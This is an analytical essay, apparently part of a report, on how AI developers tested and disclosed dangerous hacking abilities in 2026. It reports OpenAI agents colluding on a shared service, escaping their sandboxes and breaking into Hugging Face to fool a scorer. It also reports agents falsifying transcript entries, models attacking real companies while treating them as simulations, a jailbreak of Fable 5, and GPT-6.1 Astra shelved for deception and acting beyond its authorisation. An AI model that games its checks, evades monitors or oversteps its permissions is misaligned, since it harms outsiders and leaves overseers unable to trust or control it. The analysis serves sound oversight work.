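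curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, had a broader doubt. He wrote that he saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found flaws "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools had. His remark appears in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an assessment of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Epoch AI separated finding flaws from exploiting them, and reached different conclusions about the two.

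To measure the ability to exploit flaws, it combined about fifteen tests into an index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. The ability to find flaws was harder to judge. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws entered in public records was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But the partners had also just received up to $100 million in credits to spend on searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The start-up AISLE claimed that even small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. But recognising an already published flaw is much easier than finding it in a large program, so this doesn't show that the small models would have found the flaws first.

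Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's abilities weren't just hype. It thought the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it produced fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered. That advantage is less dramatic than Anthropic's announcement suggested, but it could matter a lot to maintainers who don't have time to read bad reports.

Critics also complained, correctly, that independent researchers generally couldn't use the model. This is a real weakness of withholding a model to prevent attacks, because it also prevents independent checks. The UK institute's tests and the public records of flaws partly make up for this. The partners' praise is weaker evidence, because they had received free access and several had other business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude models through their cloud services.

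Some also suspected that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the model to everyone and presented the shortage as caution. Outsiders can't rule this out. In early July, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on Claude Fable 5, a later model of this class, and after a week they were to pay extra, which suggests it was expensive to run. But a shortage of computing power wouldn't explain why Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the new model's safeguards, or why it set its filters to block many harmless requests. Both explanations could be true, and a company short of computing power would have given up unusually little by withholding the model.

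Anthropic did gain something from the arrangement, because some of the world's largest companies learned to use its most expensive model, at first on free credits, and could become paying customers. Part of the cost of withholding the model was therefore reducible, in the sense used earlier. Because Anthropic announced its decision, the decision is much weaker evidence of concern than quietly shelving the model would have been. It is still somewhat better evidence than the decision to withhold GPT-2, because Anthropic held back a model that many customers would have paid for.

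### GPT-5.5 and the release of Fable 5

Anthropic's lead over its competitors was short. By May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* By then a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that it was better than GPT-5.5 at the 32-step attack, but Epoch AI's index also put Mythos Preview clearly ahead.

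Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.5 without causing a disaster. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but weaker evidence that Mythos Preview could have been released safely, because Mythos Preview was better at writing exploits. The institute also tested only what GPT-5.5 could do when told to attack, so its results don't show how much of that help an ordinary customer could get.

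On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first Mythos-class model for the general public (Quartz, 2026). It was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went only to a small group of Glasswing partners, but it had different safeguards. Like Opus 4, Fable 5 had filters, and these blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic made them overcautious so that someone who got slightly past them would usually reach only harmless help.

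If a company tests models for its reputation, we would expect it to call a "too dangerous" model safe enough once a competitor had something similar. The timing fits that. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like this, and 18 days later it released one. But Anthropic had said in April that it would release such models once it had better safeguards, and these may have been nearly ready by 22 May. It also said that government testers, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking help. The tests are better evidence than the timing, since concern for either reputation or safety could explain the timing.

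### Why access to Fable 5 stopped

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it cut off everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, 18 days later, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

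Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order cited national security but gave no details of the concern. Most of what is known about the reason comes from Anthropic's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government acted after learning of their report. Neither company reported that anyone had used the method in an attack.

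Anthropic argued that the discovery was minor. It gave the same problems to other models and found that several less capable ones, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model released the previous year. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Amazon and the government had the original report and could have contradicted it. If that result is correct, the suspension removed a model available to hundreds of millions of people to prevent something they could still do with competing models.

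The government may have been less worried about those flaws than about what else the method might make possible. Anthropic had been warning for two months that a model of this kind would be dangerous without safeguards, so an official who believed it had some reason to react strongly when researchers got past them. Such warnings may attract customers, but here they probably also helped cause the company to lose 18 days of sales. That complicates the simplest version of the charge that the company exaggerated the danger to attract customers.

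Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic said that government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. But a filter trained against one method doesn't necessarily stop the next, and Anthropic doubts that anyone can make a model immune to jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed that the industry rate each jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find out about. By that standard, the Amazon method would score low at least on added ability.

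Another prediction was that a reputation-seeking company would welcome regulation in general but oppose particular rules that let someone else stop a release. Anthropic said governments should be able to block unsafe releases, then objected when one blocked its own, which at first seems to fit the prediction. But it objected on the grounds that competing models could do the same things, and it asked for a clear legal process. A company that wanted effective rules could reasonably object to an unexplained order that applied only to its own models.

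### Whether defenders gained useful time

In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to defenders, which helped them find flaws, and withheld it from everyone else, which kept attackers from using it. Only the second benefit came from withholding the model, because defenders would also have had it under a general release. Keeping it from attackers was probably more valuable than it would have been for a model that was only good at spotting flaws, since Mythos Preview's clearest improvement was in writing exploits.

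The value of the delay depends on how defenders used it. Sixty-three days passed between the announcement and the release of Fable 5, which was long enough for companies that could repair their own software to do a lot. Mozilla's 271 repairs are the best example, and one release from Palo Alto Networks had more than five times as many patches as usual.

Open-source software did much worse. By 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. That is 14 per cent of the flaws they knew about, and about 2 per cent of the nearly 3,900 that Anthropic expected to be real. The count probably missed some repairs, and more must have followed. But security researchers normally give maintainers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, which is longer than the period between the two launches. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because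 they couldn't keep up.

A patch also protects only the people who install it. Carlini and colleagues had found that Mythos Preview could turn a publicly known flaw that many users hadn't yet patched into a working exploit. Repairs published during those nine weeks therefore protected users who installed them, but also gave attackers with a good enough model flaws to look for on everyone else's machines.

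Defenders still had some time left after 9 June, because Fable 5 had filters and Mythos 5 stayed restricted. In October Anthropic was still limiting its models' strongest hacking abilities to security professionals who applied for access, with three levels depending on their work. The date that matters to defenders is when attackers get a model this capable without filters, from Anthropic or anyone else. Nobody has shown how many attacks the delay prevented, and there may be no way to count them.

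So withholding Mythos Preview probably did some good, mostly for large companies with engineers to spare, and was much better founded than withholding GPT-2. Defenders could have used the time better if more people had been available to make repairs. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits, which participants could use to find more flaws, and gave $4 million to organisations that support open-source maintainers. By May, Anthropic said progress depended on how fast people could check and repair the flaws already found.

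## The Hugging Face break-in, July 2026: harm done during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that operate a computer by themselves. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack the company, and OpenAI didn't realise they had until a week after the attack ended. This test itself harmed an outsider, unlike the testing of GPT-4o, which missed a fault that later reached users.

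### How the agents got in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of text called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its products from helping hackers, to measure the most the models could do. For protection, it relied on sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. It intended each agent to work alone, but they all shared a service that supplied software packages.

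Some of the tasks were impossible, which ExploitGym's designers had not intended. On 8 July an agent stuck on one of them posted a request for help on the shared service, and other agents found it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with another research organisation, Redwood Research.

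Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag. But they inferred from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. Some reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the shared service. They found login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and used these together with flaws in the company's systems to break in. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which did not improve their scores.

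They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets that the public uses, but the company had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but safety filters meant to stop attackers blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download.

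OpenAI (2026) first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. From about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, METR concluded that they mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher who took part in the investigation, writes in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that a few agents had other reasons, such as looking for a solution to their own task. He adds that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Still, some noted that the attack was probably unauthorised and joined it anyway.

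Three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where its report notes otherwise. The scope left out most of what had happened before July, so the account of the early warnings comes from OpenAI.

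### The warnings and the order of disclosure

According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, agents first left notes for one another on 12 May, during training. By 26 May some had got onto the internet without permission, and around then an OpenAI team noticed both behaviours. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents using the message board during a hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. By 4 July the agents had overloaded the shared service and put it out of action. Responders then found that the agents had also taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

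In the expected-value formula, this was mostly a failure of P(acted on). OpenAI had evidence of the problem three times before the break-in, and it was much firmer than the unease of GPT-4o's testers. The company says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or grasp its importance. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes some of the signals could have led to an earlier response.

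Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July another alert prompted OpenAI to investigate its agents, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. They asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and learned that it had already cancelled two while responding to the attack. This was how OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

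The announcement is weak evidence about OpenAI's motives, because OpenAI had little choice by then. Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI system during its investigation and would probably have worked out the connection. OpenAI's publication of the missed warnings in August is somewhat better evidence of candour. But a group of state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI to preserve its records, so it may have expected the warnings to come out.

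### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found that Claude models had broken into three organisations. Meta and Google had similar incidents. Anthropic, Meta and Google had all been working with Irregular, an outside firm that builds hacking tests, and in each case someone had left a connection to the internet open by mistake.

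| Developer | When it happened | When it became public | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible |
| Anthropic (three organisations) | April onwards | 30 July | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement |
| Meta | Date not published | 5 August | The Information reported it and Meta confirmed it |
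| Anthropic (a fourth incident) | January | 9 September | Anthropic found it while preparing records for METR |
| Google (three companies) | May | 18 September | Google confirmed it after the Wall Street Journal asked |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company had told Claude the exercises were simulations without internet access. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

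Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Anthropic could perhaps have told the victims privately and said nothing in public, as Google later did. Its public disclosure is therefore better evidence of concern than OpenAI's. Anthropic also used the disclosure to say that its incidents were quite different from OpenAI's and closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. But Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Finds Another Claude Hacking Incident Months After It Happened* (2026) reports that by September Anthropic had identified "biased reasoning" and "recklessness" in the models across the incidents.

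Irregular had told Google at the end of July. Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks, then argued that it had not needed to disclose anything because the model did no harm and stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) quotes Jack Cable of the security start-up Corridor, who objected that models were going out of bounds and "doing actual cyberattacks". OpenAI's agents had taken over a German-language wiki to exchange messages, and OpenAI also chose not to disclose this until Reuters made it public, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

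### Whether the alarming results are staged

OpenAI plainly didn't stage the attack on Hugging Face, since Hugging Face reported it first and the full story made OpenAI look careless. But OpenAI did some advertising in its July announcement, where it described "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models.

Google's silence is harder to reconcile with the charge that companies inflate alarming results for publicity. Google could have announced in July that a model had broken into three companies, but it evidently expected the news to be embarrassing or at best unhelpful. Its silence also means that companies publish only some of their alarming results, and outsiders can't tell how many others there are.

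The incidents also bear on an objection to Anthropic's blackmail test, in which staff deliberately removed every acceptable option. Something similar happened by accident at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. In Anthropic's January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but the command failed because of an error in the test software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that the model tried to give up seven more times during the run but also broke into a third party's machine.

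Engineers can accidentally give a model an impossible task, and some models then do things nobody asked for. That makes the blackmail test look less contrived than it did in 2025, though a handful of incidents can't show how often this happens. Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no break-ins beyond the four it had disclosed.

However, most of the incidents are weak evidence of extraordinary hacking skill. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and Irregular said the same of Meta's case in general terms. Only OpenAI's agents found new flaws in both the software that confined them and the systems of the company they attacked. The Hugging Face break-in is therefore stronger evidence than all the other incidents combined against the suspicion that developers exaggerate how well their models can hack.

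### Whether testing still makes people safer

The formula for the value of a test counted the cost of testing and delay, but not the harm a test can do. In the first example with invented numbers, testing produced a net gain of $10 million. If the test also had a one in a hundred chance of causing $1 billion of damage to outsiders, the expected damage would be $10 million, which would cancel the gain. A company that would pay for only a tenth of that damage might run the test anyway.

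This doesn't mean OpenAI should have skipped the test. Its agents had started using the message board and getting onto the internet during training in May, so they would have had both habits even without ExploitGym. But those habits were especially dangerous in the hacking test, because OpenAI had told the agents to attack something and had removed the filters. OpenAI and Anthropic each say that the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked what happened. These are the companies' own assessments, but it is at least plausible that a model is most dangerous during tests of its dangerous capabilities.

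Better isolation would keep most of the benefit of such tests and remove much of the risk. Some of it would be easy. Anthropic admits that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the test logs as they came in could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. It also thinks Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if the instructions had clearly specified which systems were off limits.

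The break-in produced useful knowledge. OpenAI reported the flaws in the shared service to its maker, withdrew the research model and later paused some of its training. Without the break-in, Anthropic might not have found its own incidents for months. But part of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part in the testing.

### Why release may be the wrong checkpoint

A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible for the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sold, accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity. A rule requiring developers to test every model before release would not have covered the prototype.

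METR had warned about this in January 2025. Its essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and toys, because they can't do much damage before they are sold. But a thief could steal the weights of an unreleased AI model, an employee could misuse the model in secret, or it could pursue its own aims while staff were training it or using it for their work. METR thinks AI developers should have to take precautions long before they have a product, as researchers who study dangerous pathogens do.

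After the break-in, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research wrote in a post, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes the post. He expects a capable model with bad aims to do harm during training or internal tests.

How far to agree with him depends on where the worst harm is likely to come from. If it comes from models acting without anyone's instructions, the important moment is when a model first becomes capable of it, which may be months before release. If it comes from criminals and other malicious users, release still matters a great deal, because that is when most of them get access. METR allows for both in its essay, saying in a footnote that testing before release is probably necessary, and it also asks developers to do other things.

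To test earlier, developers would start before training by forecasting what the next model will be able to do. METR says they should not build models that their safeguards can't handle. During development, and at the latest before large numbers of staff start using the model, they should test it for dangerous abilities. They should also protect the weights from theft, monitor how staff and agents use the model, and disclose dangerous abilities even in models that aren't public. METR also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers, because outsiders can't otherwise tell whether a company follows its own policy on a model they have never heard of.

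There is some evidence that earlier checks could have worked at OpenAI. After the attack, the company used other AI models to search the records of a training run that had contributed to the prototype. It found that attempts to probe the computer system for hidden files and test code, and unauthorised messages between agents, had become more frequent as training went on. If staff had seen that trend at the time, they could have changed the training, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in February. But OpenAI had improved the monitoring models using what it learned from the attack, so they would probably have caught less in May.

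Testing earlier would still carry risk, because a developer would still be running a capable model without its usual safeguards, and might do so more often. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help but that it is hard to build a secure box around something much smarter than its builders. An early test also can't replace a late one, because further training changes the model. Outside testers, who already complain of having too little time before a release, would need access sooner and for longer.

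### Models that recognise a test

Mythos Preview seemed to suspect a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts. How much this matters depends on how the model's behaviour changes when it suspects one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs where it doesn't suspect a test and 1 per cent of runs where it does. If it suspects a test 29 per cent of the time, testers will measure a rate of about 7.4 per cent, which is too low but still alarming. If it suspects a test 90 per cent of the time, they will measure 1.9 per cent and may think the problem is nearly solved.

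The 29 per cent also includes only the cases Anthropic could detect. A model might recognise a test without showing any sign of it in its reasoning. It might also consider that it is being tested and behave no differently.

The incidents of 2026 showed the opposite mistake, in which models mistook the real world for a test. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing its package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was in 2026, and didn't reconsider when real systems began installing the package. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that its target was real, but didn't stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Only the newest of the three models, which was unreleased, stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that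 three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

Test results can therefore look too good if a model is careful because it thinks someone is watching, or too bad if it is reckless because it thinks nothing is real. The reckless model is still unsafe, because it can also mistake a real system for a test when it is at work.

OpenAI's agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they tried to make their cheating look legitimate. They developed a way to make the record show one command while they ran another, and METR found deliberately falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. These were all small trials and easy to spot. But testers rely heavily on transcripts, and a clean one will be less reassuring if models get better at falsifying entries.

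### From test results to real use

A test result may not carry over to ordinary use, even if it is honest and the model did not detect the test. Anthropic's paper of 13 November 2026 gives one reason, according to Business Standard. Many safety tests judge a model on its answer to a single question, whereas people have whole conversations with it. A user planning a romance scam might say that he wants to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, even though the whole conversation shows that he is looking for vulnerable people to target.

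Small failure rates also add up over a conversation. A model with a 2 per cent chance of giving a harmful answer at each step would have about a 33 per cent chance of giving at least one in twenty steps, if the steps were independent. Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, and failing the tested model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

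The paper also warns that the AI models that mark these tests tend to give higher marks to longer answers and to models from their own developer, and may pass a harmful answer because it comes with a warning. Test questions can also end up in a model's training data, in which case the model may score well only because it was trained on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the research by an international panel of experts, similarly concludes that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

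Tests can also make models look more dangerous than they are. In the laboratory trial described earlier, novices got much less practical help from AI than scores on written biology tests had suggested. For hacking, the Hugging Face break-in suggests that tests can make models look safer than they are. The UK AI Security Institute had left open how models would do against well-defended networks. Hugging Face's defenders detected and stopped the attack, but only after agents had got deep into its systems.

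Part of the reason is that ExploitGym scored each agent separately. METR found that the agents did things together that none could have done alone, partly because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A test of one agent would have underestimated what 700 could do. A developer could measure this by letting many agents cooperate, but would need much better isolation than OpenAI had in July.

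## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026: one model restricted, one shelved

In the eleven weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused training twice, released its best hacking model, GPT-6 Astra, with restrictions, and cancelled the release of that model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. It restricted GPT-6 Astra because the model was so capable. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misreported its own work and took unauthorised actions. That reason is less flattering, which makes the cancellation harder to explain as advertising than Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview, though OpenAI had other reasons to cancel.

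### What the tests of Astra found

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI was promoting Astra's mathematics. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess ‘critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had just published the model's solutions to ten long-standing problems. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model reaches that threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

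By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was over the threshold, and *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, staff built a newer version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it used two previously unreported flaws. Security experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that took over the computer's command line when the browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user's account full control.

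One browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, so OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short of the threshold. It chose the stricter reading, as Anthropic had when assessing Claude Opus 4 for biological weapons risk.

OpenAI also had to show that criminals couldn't easily use these abilities. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of jailbreaks for hacking requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Even with this improvement, ten independent attempts would get past the model at least once about 59 per cent of the time, so OpenAI adds filters and watches for suspicious accounts.

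### Two tests that disagreed

Astra might also attack something without a criminal asking it to. OpenAI tested for this by giving each model the hardest ExploitGym tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a break-in in 56 per cent of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 per cent for Sol and zero for Astra, which it calls the world's "most intelligent and aligned model".

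On 28 September, however, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5 to carry out an unauthorised supply-chain attack. Such an attack tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else. The institute stressed that it had used only simulated systems, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

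Astra behaved much better than Sol in OpenAI's test but worse than Sol in the institute's. One possible reason is that OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, and that training may have worked best in situations like the Hugging Face break-in, on which OpenAI had modelled its test. Astra may also have recognised that OpenAI's test was a trap.

The institute's result comes from simulations, so it doesn't show how often Astra would do this when ordinary customers use it. But it is a reason to be wary when a developer reports a zero on a test it designed itself.

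### What OpenAI restricted

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations and then to most paying customers. It limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

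OpenAI promoted the launch heavily. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most tasks. In the launch announcement, OpenAI also boasted of the perfect score on ExploitBench, which it had cited two days earlier as evidence of danger.

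The restriction shows that a test result can change what customers get. But it is weak evidence of motive, because OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards, most customers don't need to write exploits, and the Critical rating made Astra sound impressive.

### The two training pauses

OpenAI first paused training after the break-in. It announced on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Staff used the time to isolate the training computers better and to extend the automatic monitoring of what models wrote and did.

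OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" but gave no sum. It did estimate that monitoring, an installment cost in the terms used earlier, uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* called this a more honest measure of the remaining danger than any launch claim, because nobody would use a fifth of their computing power to watch a problem they considered solved. The actual share is less than a fifth, since OpenAI doesn't monitor everything it runs, but the argument is still good because computing power used for monitoring can't also train or run a product.

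Axios pointed out that Anthropic had insisted, days before OpenAI's announcement, that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI slowed down while its closest rival carried on, as one would expect of a company that tests mainly to prevent harm. But OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, and it could hardly have kept training them in the same environment.

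The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access got through a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, the new monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but staff didn't stop the run until about two and a half hours later. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause an activity if they could not dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. If this alert was top priority, the monitoring worked but staff responded far too slowly.

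OpenAI then suspended other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. On 17 November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access. By that account, this pause probably lasted longer than the first, though Bloomberg calls it brief.

### Why GPT-6.1 Astra failed

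On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain said the model also fell short in how it told users about the work it had done.

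The Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did not always describe its actions accurately. It sometimes continued tasks without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which the Journal did not name.

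OpenAI's models sometimes give up before finishing a hard task, which the company calls "model laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra did this less, an improvement that customers want. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, Jain said it remains difficult to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it inside its permitted scope. The improvement and the fault may have had the same cause. An agent trained to finish the job can treat a missing permission as one more obstacle, and it may learn to get round it unless the training also penalises overstepping.

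After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat deception as a reason to block a launch, and it apparently did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the reports contain no scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the model fell short of the standard narrowly, as "didn't quite" suggests, or by a lot. Without scores, they also can't estimate how much harm the cancellation prevented.

### What OpenAI gave up

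OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. If it would otherwise have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade. In the meantime, OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* gives the model's price for developers as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. So OpenAI lost only the extra sales a better model would have brought, and none of the reports estimates those.

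Suppose, as a guess, that the sales would have come to $10 million a day. The delay would then have cost OpenAI between $170 million and $470 million. But OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg, and a 0.1 per cent change in that valuation is worth $1.25 billion. Unless the guess is much too low, investors' reaction to the cancellation could easily have mattered more to OpenAI than the sales.

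OpenAI could also recover part of what it had spent on the model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and give it more reinforcement learning for later versions of GPT-6. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra came from that work, but the wait did not leave OpenAI with a worse product. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* sets prices 20 per cent below GPT-6 Astra's and claims a higher score on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost.

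The timing was bad for publicity because the news broke a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Other reasons to shelve it

OpenAI kept launching other models. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol appeared within days of the cancellation. The cancellation was less costly because customers still had something new to buy. These launches aren't a sign of bad faith, since a company that takes its tests seriously would still sell the models that pass.

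The second training pause may have kept OpenAI from fixing GPT-6.1 Astra in time for October. The repair would probably have required more training on tasks that use tools, and OpenAI had suspended that kind of training a few days earlier. If so, OpenAI had to either release the model with the fault or not release it.

OpenAI was also under legal and political pressure. Fifteen state attorneys general had ordered it to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face break-in, and Alabama had opened its own investigation. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Releasing an agent that OpenAI had found deceptive in its own tests would have given these officials an example to use against the company. This is the most convincing of the rival explanations,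 because even a company that cared nothing about its users would have seen the legal and political risk.

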